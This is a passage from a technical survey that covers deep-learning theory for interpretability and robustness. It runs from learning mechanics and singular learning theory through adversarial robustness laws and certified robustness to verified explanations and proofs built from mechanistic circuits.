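Simon and colleagues suggest that learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. Researchers could use learning mechanics to test assumptions that work on circuits usually takes for granted, such as that features are directions, that few are active at once, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. It could also explain how circuits form during training. Simon and colleagues admit that learning mechanics would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

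Sceptics point out that decades of work have produced no such theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the most informative systems are recent and that major sciences usually take decades. They answer the objection that language models are too complicated by arguing that theories of small parts are already useful, for example in choosing learning rates. Both replies are fair, although a theory that helps choose a learning rate does not explain a model's decision. Nguyen is less impressed by the laws found so far, noting that they typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity holds on the Earth's surface and for the Moon's orbit.

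Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is another route to the same goal. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function, so the best solutions often form flat valleys. As ε shrinks, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ. The exponent λ (unrelated to the curvature above) is called the learning coefficient, and it is smaller when more of the weights around a solution have nearly the same loss. For the loss w², λ is ½, and the weights within 0.0001 of the minimum loss span a width of 0.02. For w⁴, λ is ¼ and the width is 0.2.

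In a Bayesian treatment with n examples, a solution with loss L per example and complexity λ has a score of about nL + λ ln n, and the solution with the lowest score dominates. Suppose solution A has L = 0.11 and λ = 5, and solution B has L = 0.10 and λ = 50. A dominates up to about 49,000 examples, after which B does. The theory therefore predicts sudden switches between kinds of solution as n grows. If A and B use different features, faithful explanations would switch too. Simon and colleagues welcome this programme as a different toolkit for the same task. But the formula describes an average over all plausible weights, while ordinary training follows a single path, so applying it to real networks requires further argument.

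### Average error and the grounds for a decision

A proof that a network errs on exactly 5% of new images would barely constrain its explanations. The functions x₁ and 101x₁ − 100x₂ have the same error on any data with x₁ = x₂, even though they weight the inputs very differently. An average error of 5% is also compatible with an adversarial input close to every image, since such inputs almost never occur by chance.

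*The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) analyses a linear model that performs well on average before it becomes resistant to attack. Each input has one informative coordinate, which alone determines the label, and many irrelevant ones. In the simplest version, the model learns from one example, and its weights are that example multiplied by a constant. With 1,000 irrelevant coordinates that each have a variance of 1, and an informative one with a variance of 100, the paper's formulas give an average squared error of 0.09 for the best constant, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The informative coordinate gets a weight of 0.091, and each irrelevant one typically gets 0.009.

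On random inputs the irrelevant terms mostly cancel, but an attacker who aligns a change with them can shift the prediction by 1, a typical size for the label. This change is only a ninth as long as the irrelevant part of the input, and a change of the same length in a random direction would shift the prediction by about 0.03. The model's gradient map is its list of weights. It correctly ranks the informative coordinate first, but 91% of its squared length lies on coordinates unrelated to the label, and a different training example would change the order of those. More data reduces the problem, but resisting attack takes more examples than reaching a low test error.

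The same tools can apply to quantities other than error. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) uses average-case methods to derive an exact formula for how well a simple memory network resists attack. Wilson's bound holds for any bounded loss, so the loss could be the distance a heat map moves when noise is added to the image. The bound would then guarantee that explanations of new images are not much less steady than explanations of the training images. It would not make either set steady, and a held-out test would measure steadiness on new images more precisely.

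Some results on implicit bias do bear directly on explanations. When a linear model starts from zero, gradient descent gives it no weight in directions that the training data don't constrain, so its gradient with respect to the input is zero in those directions. A similar theorem for deep networks would be valuable, but Simon and colleagues report that precise accounts of the bias exist only in highly specific settings.

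They also describe an empirical law, the neural feature ansatz, that links a network's weights to its input gradients. If W₁ holds the weights of the first layer, then after training

W₁ᵀW₁ is roughly proportional to the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the data.

Someone could therefore use the weights to find which input directions the network responds to overall. For max(x₁, x₂), if each input is larger half the time, the average is ½ for each feature and 0 for the pair. This correctly shows that both features matter equally, but it doesn't show which one decided a particular case or that the gradient jumps from one to the other.

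A formal definition of a feature, another of Simon and colleagues' open problems, would help more. When two sparse autoencoders find different features in the same network, nobody can say whether one is wrong or both are right. A good definition would settle that, perhaps by showing that no unique set of features exists. Similarity between networks also matters, because explanations based on representations that all good networks share would survive retraining. But Simon and colleagues caution that how similar two networks look depends crucially on the measure used.

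AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, which could speed up all of this work. Simon and colleagues thought it unlikely that AI working in isolation would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, but that forecast now looks less likely to hold. In a smaller example from learning theory, GPT 5.5 helped Qiu and colleagues with calculations for their argument that the actual length of their code stays close to its expected length.

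A system that proves theorems needs a statement to prove, and there are few good statements about explanations. Caraker and colleagues' impossibility proof took four lines once they had defined what makes a ranking faithful, stable and full. Nguyen argues, using the example of "intelligence", that a field's concepts determine what it has to explain and what counts as evidence. The same point applies equally to "feature". Theorists also lack a good mathematical description of natural images and text, and much of their work assumes far simpler data.

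Fast provers could also help with definitions, by letting researchers quickly work out what a proposed definition implies and drop it if the consequences are absurd. AI systems may eventually propose good definitions themselves. Someone would still have to check that a definition captures what a doctor or an auditor wants to know, because this can't be proved mathematically.

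## What theories of robustness explain

A network can generalise well and still be easy to fool, so some theorists study robustness directly. Thériault gives the usual reason, which is that adversarial attacks are hard to prevent because they are poorly understood. Theorists have three main explanations for why ordinary training produces accurate but vulnerable models: the training set may be too small, the network may have too few parameters, or training may reach a vulnerable solution even though a robust one exists.

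### Too few examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared how many examples a learner needs to be accurate and to be robust. In their main model, an example with label y (+1 or −1) is

x = yθ + noise

where θ is an unknown list of d numbers with length √d, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ. The learner estimates θ by averaging y·x over its examples. It then classifies a new input by the sign of its product with this estimate.

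Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. Estimating θ from one example is enough for over 99.9% accuracy on ordinary inputs. But as in Ranade and Sahai's linear model, errors in the estimate that mostly cancel on ordinary inputs add up under attack. An attacker who can shift every input coordinate by 0.5 cuts accuracy almost to zero. With ten examples, the estimate gives more than 99% accuracy under the same attack.

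Schmidt and colleagues proved that the gap grows with the dimension d. When the noise is low enough for one example to give good accuracy, resisting shifts of size ε can take about ε²√d examples. They also proved that, at their chosen noise level, no learning algorithm trained on fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples does much better than guessing under attack. With so few examples, even the best estimate of θ is small in every coordinate, so the attacker can subtract it from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. The learner then cannot tell the classes apart.

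The researchers saw a similar pattern in real networks trained on photographs, which are very different from two random clouds of points. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training pictures almost perfectly, even under attack. On test pictures, it scored 87% without an attack and 47% with one. On a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

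The theory also led to a testable prediction. If every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, rounding each one to the nearer value undoes any shift smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough for robustness. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so a rounding layer should help with digits but not with colour photographs. In tests on digits, the layer gave nearly the best robustness then known against moderate attacks, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. These results confirmed the prediction and showed that digits are an unusually easy case.

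*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into a part for wrong predictions and a part for predictions that change when the attack alters the input. The second part can be measured without labels, so unlabelled images, which are cheaper to collect, can help reduce it. A training method based on this idea improved robustness on digits and CIFAR-10.

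Adversarially trained models can lose accuracy on unaltered inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in simple models, this drop in accuracy can grow with more training data before it shrinks.

### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit that depends on the size of the model. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples with d features each, and some of the labels are noise. If it fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

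L ≥ √(nd/p)

For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million. A model with one million parameters then has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 7, and the bound falls to 1 at 47 million parameters. With labels of −1 and +1 and inputs of length about 1, a change of length 0.29 would be enough to turn one label into the other at a slope of 7, compared with a change of length 2 at a slope of 1.

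The proof counts functions:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. For many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all of its outputs lie close to their average, a property called isoperimetry. It therefore rarely outputs both +1 and −1, and the chance that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
2. With p parameters of limited size, there are only about e^p noticeably different functions.
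3. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

Later papers have relaxed the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends it to other kinds of data. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke showed that some limit is necessary with three layers by constructing networks with huge weights that violate the law. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers also need more parameters than fitting the data requires.

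A smooth fit can still be useless. To show that about nd parameters are enough, Bubeck and Sellke used a function that stores every training example:

f(x) = Σ y_i · g(‖x − x_i‖)

where g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the distance grows from 0 to 1. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, this function fits every label and has a small Lipschitz constant. But a new random point is almost always more than 1 away from every stored one, so the output is 0. The function is smooth and has learned nothing.

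The law also doesn't imply that training a large network will make it smooth. It doesn't apply to a small network if engineers stop training before the network starts to fit the noise. The law concerns the steepest slope anywhere, but the average squared slope of a model that fits the data can be extremely small, so the law implies very little about the gradient map of a typical image. Even when a model has a small Lipschitz constant, its gradient can jump, as in the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂).

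Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with real networks, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so they replaced d with a smaller effective dimension. For the 60,000 digits, an effective dimension of 15 to 150 means the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by others, accuracy under attack had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had at most about one billion.

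The ImageNet figure depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40, which with 14 million images gives only 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. They give reasons why such estimates may be too low for this purpose. Still, if the required number of parameters can vary this much, a test on ImageNet could hardly refute the law.

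### Training that prefers the vulnerable solution

Even with enough data and parameters, training may miss a robust solution. Suppose inputs have 10,000 features and fall into 100 tight clusters. Inputs in cluster i have a value of about 100 on feature i and about 0 on every other feature. The label is +1 for clusters 1 to 50 and −1 for clusters 51 to 100. A network can solve this task with one unit per cluster:

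f(x) = Σ_{i=1..50} ReLU(x_i/50 − 1) − Σ_{i=51..100} ReLU(x_i/50 − 1)

or with one unit per class, which adds up the features of all its clusters:

f(x) = 0.01 · ReLU(x_1 + … + x_50) − 0.01 · ReLU(x_51 + … + x_100)

Both networks correctly output +1 or −1 at the centre of every cluster. To fool the second network on an input from cluster 1, an attacker can lower each of the first 50 features by 1 and raise each of the next 50 by 1. This change has length 10 and makes both sums 50, so the decision is about to flip. In the first network, each unit stays off until its own feature passes 50, so no change shorter than 50 can flip the decision.

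Ordinary training favours the second network because its weights are smaller. Earlier theorems had shown where gradient descent with tiny steps ends up, using standard losses, once it classifies every training example correctly. The weights turn towards a solution of

minimise ½‖θ‖², with y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example

or at least towards a point that meets the first-order conditions for one. The robust network needs a separate unit and a negative bias for every cluster, which makes it expensive by this measure.

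| | One unit per cluster | One unit per class |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights and biases | about 200 | about 0.3 |
| Length of change needed to flip the decision | at least 50 | just over 10 |
| Gradient map for an input in cluster 1 | feature 1 only | features 1–50 equally, and sometimes 51–100 |
| Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 | all credit to feature 1 | nearly all credit to feature 1 |

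The example also links vulnerability to fragile explanations. Slight noise makes the sum of features 51 to 100 positive about half the time, which switches the second unit on. The averaging network's gradient map then gains 50 features, although the output barely changes. The robust network's map stays the same. In this case, making the predictions robust would also make the gradient map steadier and easier to read. Integrated gradients, however, gives almost the same result for both networks, so it doesn't show that one is much easier to fool.

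In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that two-layer ReLU networks end up vulnerable when their training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, even though robust networks exist. Their theorem covers only attacks on the training examples and, in its basic form, only small training sets. In experiments on artificial data, the same kind of attack also worked with much larger training sets. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

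*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs drawn from k clusters. A change with length of order √(d/k), which is √(10,000/100) = 10 in the example, is enough to fool the trained network. The same change, with its sign reversed for the other class, works on almost every input and on every network that training can reach. Similarly, one small change can fool a real network on many inputs, and attacks often transfer between real networks. The paper's result holds at any width, so in its setting the extra parameters required by Bubeck and Sellke's law would not help. If the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example would be accurate and robust.

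Both papers describe where training would end if it went on forever. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead analysed a finite number of gradient descent steps and proved that each unit's weights approach the average of the cluster centres in its class. Their assumptions are far from practice. For k clusters, the number of features must be at least of order k¹⁰, which is about ten billion for ten clusters if the constant is 1, though they say they did not look for the weakest possible conditions.

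They also proved that training on cluster labels instead of the two class labels makes the network learn the clusters separately and become as robust as possible, up to a constant. They tested this on ResNet18, a real image network. One copy learned to sort CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes. Another learned all ten classes, and the researchers then combined its outputs into the same two groups. The second copy was more robust, and the same happened when the two groups were odd and even digits.

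This result supports the prediction but doesn't establish the mechanism, since finer labels could help for other reasons. Finer labels also leave most of the problem unsolved. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues tested used all ten labels, and small attacks still cut its accuracy to 2%. Each label may cover further clusters, such as different breeds and poses of dogs, but nobody has a full list of them.

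### Ordinary training that ends in a robust solution

The preference for averaging depends on the design of the network. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced ReLU with a version that penalises a unit for pointing away from its input. For an input of length 1, the unit's output becomes

ReLU(w·x) · cos^(p−1)(angle between w and x)

Ordinary ReLU is the case p = 1. A unit that averages 50 clusters at right angles has a cosine of 1/√50 with each of them. With p = 3, its response to each cluster falls by a factor of 50, while the response of a unit that points at one cluster stays the same. Training therefore favours keeping the clusters separate. With 100 clusters whose centres have length 1, the size of the input change needed to flip a decision rises from about 0.1 to about 0.71.

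In that paper, Min and Vidal proved that the separate solution is robust but only conjectured that training would find it. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved the conjecture for one kind of data, again round clusters at right angles. It showed that training a two-layer network of this kind in infinitely small steps, without adversarial examples, finds an optimally robust classifier.

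The earlier paper also reports that shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust on real datasets than shallow ReLU networks. Whether this carries over to deep networks is a separate question. Other researchers had already used a similar penalty on angles to make networks easier to interpret, so the idea is promising for explanations too, although Min and Vidal's theorems do not cover explanations.

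Training that eventually reaches a robust solution may also take too long. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two units and two training points, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent approaches it, but the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. If the boundary is 0.1 away after 1,000 steps, it will be 0.05 away after a million steps and 0.025 away after a trillion.

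Smorodinsky and colleagues think it highly improbable that larger networks converge faster. This is a guess, since larger networks may be able to converge in ways that a two-unit network can't. Slow convergence also matters less when training starts near a good solution. A boundary 0.1 from the centre already has 90% of the best possible margin.

### What adversarial training converges to

Theorists have also analysed adversarial training itself, mostly in linear models, where the worst attack has an exact formula. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to c, the loss on one example is

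ln(1 + exp(−y w·x + c Σ|w_j|))

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction with the largest margin under attack. Earlier proofs required step sizes exponentially small in the dimension, but theirs allows any constant step size. Convergence is again slow, at a rate of ln(ln t)/ln t.

One of their examples shows how adversarial training changes an explanation. Two inputs, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), are both labelled +1, and the attacker can shift each feature by ¼. Ordinary training tends towards weights proportional to (2, 1). Adversarial training tends towards (1, 0), because the attacker can reduce the second feature of the first input to zero. The second feature therefore disappears from the gradient map.

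The loss behaves worse than the weights. Feng and Paudice proved that for any fixed length of training, there is a dataset on which the loss is still well above its minimum at the end. On such data, the loss also keeps rising from time to time, however long training lasts. In experiments with neural networks, they found that the loss's sharpest curvature with respect to the weights, not the input, first rose and then drifted far below 2/η, the level it hovers around in ordinary training.

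There is also a theorem for transformers, though only for a very simplified kind. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) concerns models that learn a new classification task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. Its result about training covers a two-layer model in which only one matrix, in the last layer, is trained. Real transformers have many more layers, all of them trained, and process data that can't be described as a few round clusters.

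### Whether theory came before practice

Much of this work explains what engineers had already found. Experiments had repeatedly shown that larger networks are more robust before Bubeck and Sellke explained why. Stopping adversarial training early had already worked in a 2020 experiment, which Bubeck and Sellke cite as confirmation. Researchers had seen attacks transfer between networks years before Frei and colleagues proved that this must happen in their model. Finer labels also had a precedent, since labelling the parts of objects had made recognition systems more robust.

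In a few cases, the theory came before the method. Schmidt and colleagues worked out where rounding would help before they tested it, Zhai and colleagues derived a training method from a theorem, and Min and Vidal designed an activation function to change which solutions training tends to find. These are successes, but none has replaced adversarial training. Rounding works only on nearly black-and-white images, and the evidence for the activation function comes from shallow networks.

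One obstacle is, again, the lack of a good mathematical description of real data. In the cluster example, anyone can write down the robust network because the clusters are known. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the internal features of a trained network as approximately a mixture of round clusters and builds a provably robust classifier on top of them. This brings the theory closer to real images, but it does not explain how the network learned those features.

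## Guarantees for predictions and for explanations

A stronger attack may still fool an adversarially trained network, because the training tries only particular changes to each input. A certificate rules this out by proving that the prediction stays the same for every change up to a stated size. Researchers can now certify predictions from networks with two billion weights, and they have started to prove similar guarantees for explanations.

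### Voting under noise

The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier f into a new classifier g:

1. Choose a noise level σ.
2. Make many copies of the input and add random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy.
3. Run f on all the copies and count how often it picks each class.
4. Return the most common class as the answer of g.

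Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the top class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, no change shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter g's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of that length could move one value by 163 of 255 brightness levels, or a thousand values by 5 levels each.

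The proof considers the worst-case classifier. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the top class loses the most votes if the boundary of f is a flat plane at right angles to the change. In the example, a change of length 0.3 could then cut the top class from 90% of the votes to 75%, and a change of 0.64 could cut it to 50%.

Nobody can compute the exact shares for a neural network, so engineers estimate them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a set-up with σ = 0.25 that uses 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 10,000 more to find a lower limit for that class's share, with a 0.1% chance of error. If the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the limit is 99.93%, so the radius can't exceed about 0.80.

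Noise also lowers accuracy. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that got 67% of unaltered pictures right. At a radius of 3 they needed more noise, and the certified share fell to 12% and accuracy on unaltered pictures to 44%.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which could be a transformer, a decision tree or a list of memorised answers. Theory can therefore produce a provably robust model without anyone knowing how the model decides. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius. A better guarantee requires knowing something more about f, so understanding how f works could help.

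Smoothing the deployed model also makes its gradient map more stable. Each vote share is an average over Gaussian noise, so its gradient changes at a rate of at most about 0.48/σ², whatever f is. With σ = 0.5, moving the input a distance of 0.05 changes the gradient by at most 0.10, while the gradient itself can be as long as 0.80. A strong gradient therefore changes little, but a weak one could reverse direction. Unlike a SmoothGrad map, this gradient describes the classifier in use.

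### Networks with limited slopes

Engineers can avoid the thousands of noisy copies by building a network whose Lipschitz constant L they know in advance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, give the certified radius for a single run:

radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (√2 · L)

A large lead guarantees nothing if L is unknown. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's top class had a lead of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image, which requires a lead of only 0.34.

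Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit for L, but in ordinary networks this limit is far too high. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give 59,049. Engineers therefore build each layer to have a constant of 1, often using matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and train the network to score the correct class well above the others.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the largest such networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the answer is correct and certified.

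| Network and data | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 million weights, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| Same network | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| 2 billion weights, ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| 2 billion weights, ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, networks with the guarantee now lose only a few points of ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, where ordinary networks get well over 80%, they still lose a great deal. Smoothing had already certified 37% at a radius of 1 in 2019, though each certificate had a small chance of being wrong. Transformers are a further problem, because the output of a standard attention layer can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified in this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

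As with max(x₁, x₂), a small L doesn't make explanations steady. LipNeXt itself takes absolute values, which have a corner at zero.

Other methods train a network so that a separate calculation can certify it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that all the recent leading methods of this kind use interval bound propagation, which gives every pixel a range and calculates the resulting range of each unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and biases b have ranges with centres μ and half-widths r, its outputs before the nonlinear step have ranges with centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r. The calculation certifies an image if the correct class still scores highest in the worst case these ranges allow.

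The ranges are safe but can be much too wide. Suppose two units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the calculated range is −1 to 1 because the calculation treats the two units as if they could vary independently. Certified training pushes the network towards weights that keep the ranges narrow.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. As Brau and colleagues point out, a confidently wrong network stays that way throughout the certified region. A certificate would be valid even for the pneumonia model that relied on a metal token. Certification software can also be faulty. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference code for one method, which certified a network on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58 even though researchers could find adversarial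 examples within that radius.

### Features that settle a prediction

The same tools can prove something about an explanation. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if

2 × income + savings + years in job > 2.75,

with each feature on a scale where hers is 1. Her score is 4, so she has 1.25 to spare. Now let some features move by up to 0.5 in either direction and hold the others fixed:

| Free to vary | Largest fall in score | Approval guaranteed? |
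|---|---|---|
| Savings and years in job | 1.0 | Yes |
| Income | 1.0 | Yes |
| Income and savings | 1.5 | No |
| Income and years in job | 1.5 | No |
| All three | 2.0 | No |

Holding income fixed is therefore enough to guarantee approval, and so is holding savings and years in job fixed. Each set is a verified explanation and is minimal, meaning that releasing any of its features would break the guarantee. The two sets share no features, even though the model is a one-line formula that is easy to understand.

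Researchers in this field call such a set a "robust explanation" because the prediction is robust when the set is held fixed. The explanation itself may change a lot after a small change in the input. If the applicant's years in job were 0.76, both sets would still work. At 0.74 she has only 0.99 to spare and neither set works, so the lender has to hold income and one other feature fixed.

Greater robustness makes these explanations shorter. If one model withstands every change that another does, any set of fixed features that guarantees the weaker model's decision also guarantees the stronger one's. With a threshold of 2.25, fixing savings alone would be enough. With a threshold of 1.75, no allowed change can reverse the decision, so nothing needs fixing and the explanation is empty. The auditor would then have to allow larger changes to learn anything about why the applicant was approved.

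In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026; first released December 2025) found that explanations for traffic sign predictions had to fix 287 pixels on average for a network with 100 ReLU units, against 352 for one with 20, even though the other pixels could vary twice as far in the larger network. They inferred from these sizes that the larger network was more robust, so the comparison illustrates the link between robustness and smaller explanations but doesn't test it independently.

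The simplest way to compute such an explanation is to go through the features in order and use a verifier, a program that tries to prove robustness, to check whether each one can vary along with those already freed. The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time. If time runs out, older methods keep the feature fixed permanently. De Palma and colleagues instead mark it as unknown and let it vary in later queries. Those queries then cover more inputs, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Their method also reuses work from one query to the next.

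| Network | ReLU units (approx.) | Pictures | Allowed change | Pixels in explanation | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 20 | Digits | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Fully connected | 100 | Digits | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| Convolutional | 25,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Convolutional | 230,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |
| Convolutional | 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 733 | 109 minutes |

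The last two rows are averages over only three pictures. A digit has 784 pixels, so the largest network's explanation covers 58% of the picture and explains little. Fewer than half of those pixels, 207, came with a counterexample showing that they mattered. This still improves on the older definition, which took four hours per digit on this network and produced no counterexamples. These convolutional networks had also been through certified training, which makes them unusually easy to verify.

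Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, free many pixels at once. Pixels that are safe to free individually may not be safe to free together, just as any single feature in the lending example can vary safely but all three together can't. Their method works out the most each pixel could reduce the lead, then frees the pixels with the smallest effects until the lead is used up, much as one would with the applicant's lead of 1.25. In a neural network the pixels' effects don't simply add up, so they enclose the output between linear bounds and add up those instead. After each round they recompute the bounds for a smaller set of possible changes, which tightens them.

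On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, this cut the average explanation from 338 features to 322 and the time from 185 seconds to 7. On a fully connected network, the explanations grew slightly, from 313 features to 333. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a small residual network on CIFAR-10, where the exact method ran out of time or memory. A single round freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 on average, in about 32 minutes. They report a lower average, 241, for the full procedure. Its final step can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different sets of pictures. By either average, more than half of the pixels had to stay fixed.

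### Why exact versions do not scale

Each ReLU unit that an allowed change can switch on or off doubles the number of cases a verifier may have to consider, so forty such units give about a trillion cases. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Finding the smallest explanation also requires a search over sets of features, and a digit with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) review what is known about the difficulty of a stricter version, in which the free features can take any value. Finding the smallest set is then NP-hard even for a decision tree. It is harder still for a neural network, at a level called Σ₂ᵖ, because one has to find a set that works against every possible change. A minimal set is easier to find. This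 takes only polynomial time for a decision tree, but for a network each step still needs a verifier.

People usually regard decision trees as the most transparent models, but someone who understands every branch of a tree can still have no fast way to find the shortest guaranteed explanation of one decision. The difficulty here therefore can't come from opacity. These are worst-case results, so they leave room for the speed-ups that De Palma and colleagues achieved.

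Relaxing the guarantee doesn't necessarily make a minimal set of fixed features easier to find. A relaxed guarantee requires only that the prediction stay the same with probability at least δ when the free features vary at random. Suppose a model outputs "yes" unless two on/off features are both on, and the input has the first on and the second off. With neither feature fixed and every combination equally likely, the output is "yes" 75% of the time. Fixing the first feature lowers this to 50%, and fixing both raises it to 100%. Because fixing more features can lower this probability, freeing them one at a time no longer reliably leads to a minimal set. Finding one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

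Bassan and colleagues show that the problem disappears if one averages over inputs. In the same example, the average chance of keeping the original answer over all four inputs is 62.5% with nothing fixed, 75% with the first feature fixed and 100% with both. They prove that this average never falls as one fixes more features. One can therefore find a minimal set in polynomial time, even for a neural network, if a fixed dataset replaces the true distribution. Such a set describes which features the model relies on in general, so a rejected applicant can't learn from it what decided her case.

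### Certificates for attributions

Heat maps can have certificates too, but these differ in what they guarantee. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, treat an attribution as a choice of features to keep. They blank out the rest of the input and call the attribution stable if revealing more features doesn't change the model's answer. To guarantee this, they run the model on many copies of the masked input, keeping each revealed feature with probability λ in each copy, and average the scores. Revealing one more feature affects at most a share λ of the copies. If scores lie between 0 and 1, it can therefore shrink the top class's lead by at most 2λ. With a lead of 0.6 and λ = 1/8, revealing any two more features can't change the answer, since 0.6/0.25 = 2.4.

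For this guarantee, the model sees only an eighth of the chosen features at a time, which lowers its accuracy. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead estimate how often the model's answer stays the same when they reveal a random selection of features. For any model, about 150 trials are enough to estimate this rate to within ten percentage points with 90% confidence, without heavy smoothing. Neither guarantee prevents the attribution scores from changing when the image changes.

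*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* averages an attribution map over uniform random noise and proves a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averaged maps before and after any small change to the input. For example, the gradient of the max function flips from (1, 0) at the input (1.00, 0.99) to (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). If the noise shifts the difference between the two inputs to max by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, the averaged map moves only from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). As with other smoothed explanations, the guarantee covers the averaged map, not the deployed function's own gradient.

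### Proofs built from circuits

Most of these guarantees need no knowledge of what the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge allows better guarantees. They trained small one-layer transformers to return the largest number in a short list and tried to prove how often the transformers were right.

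One proof runs the model on every possible list, which requires no understanding of how the model works. With four positions and 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million lists, and the result is exact. A shorter proof has to use the mechanism. If the attention step mostly picks out the largest number and the next step copies it to the output, the proof can use the weights to bound how much the other numbers could interfere, without running the model on every list.

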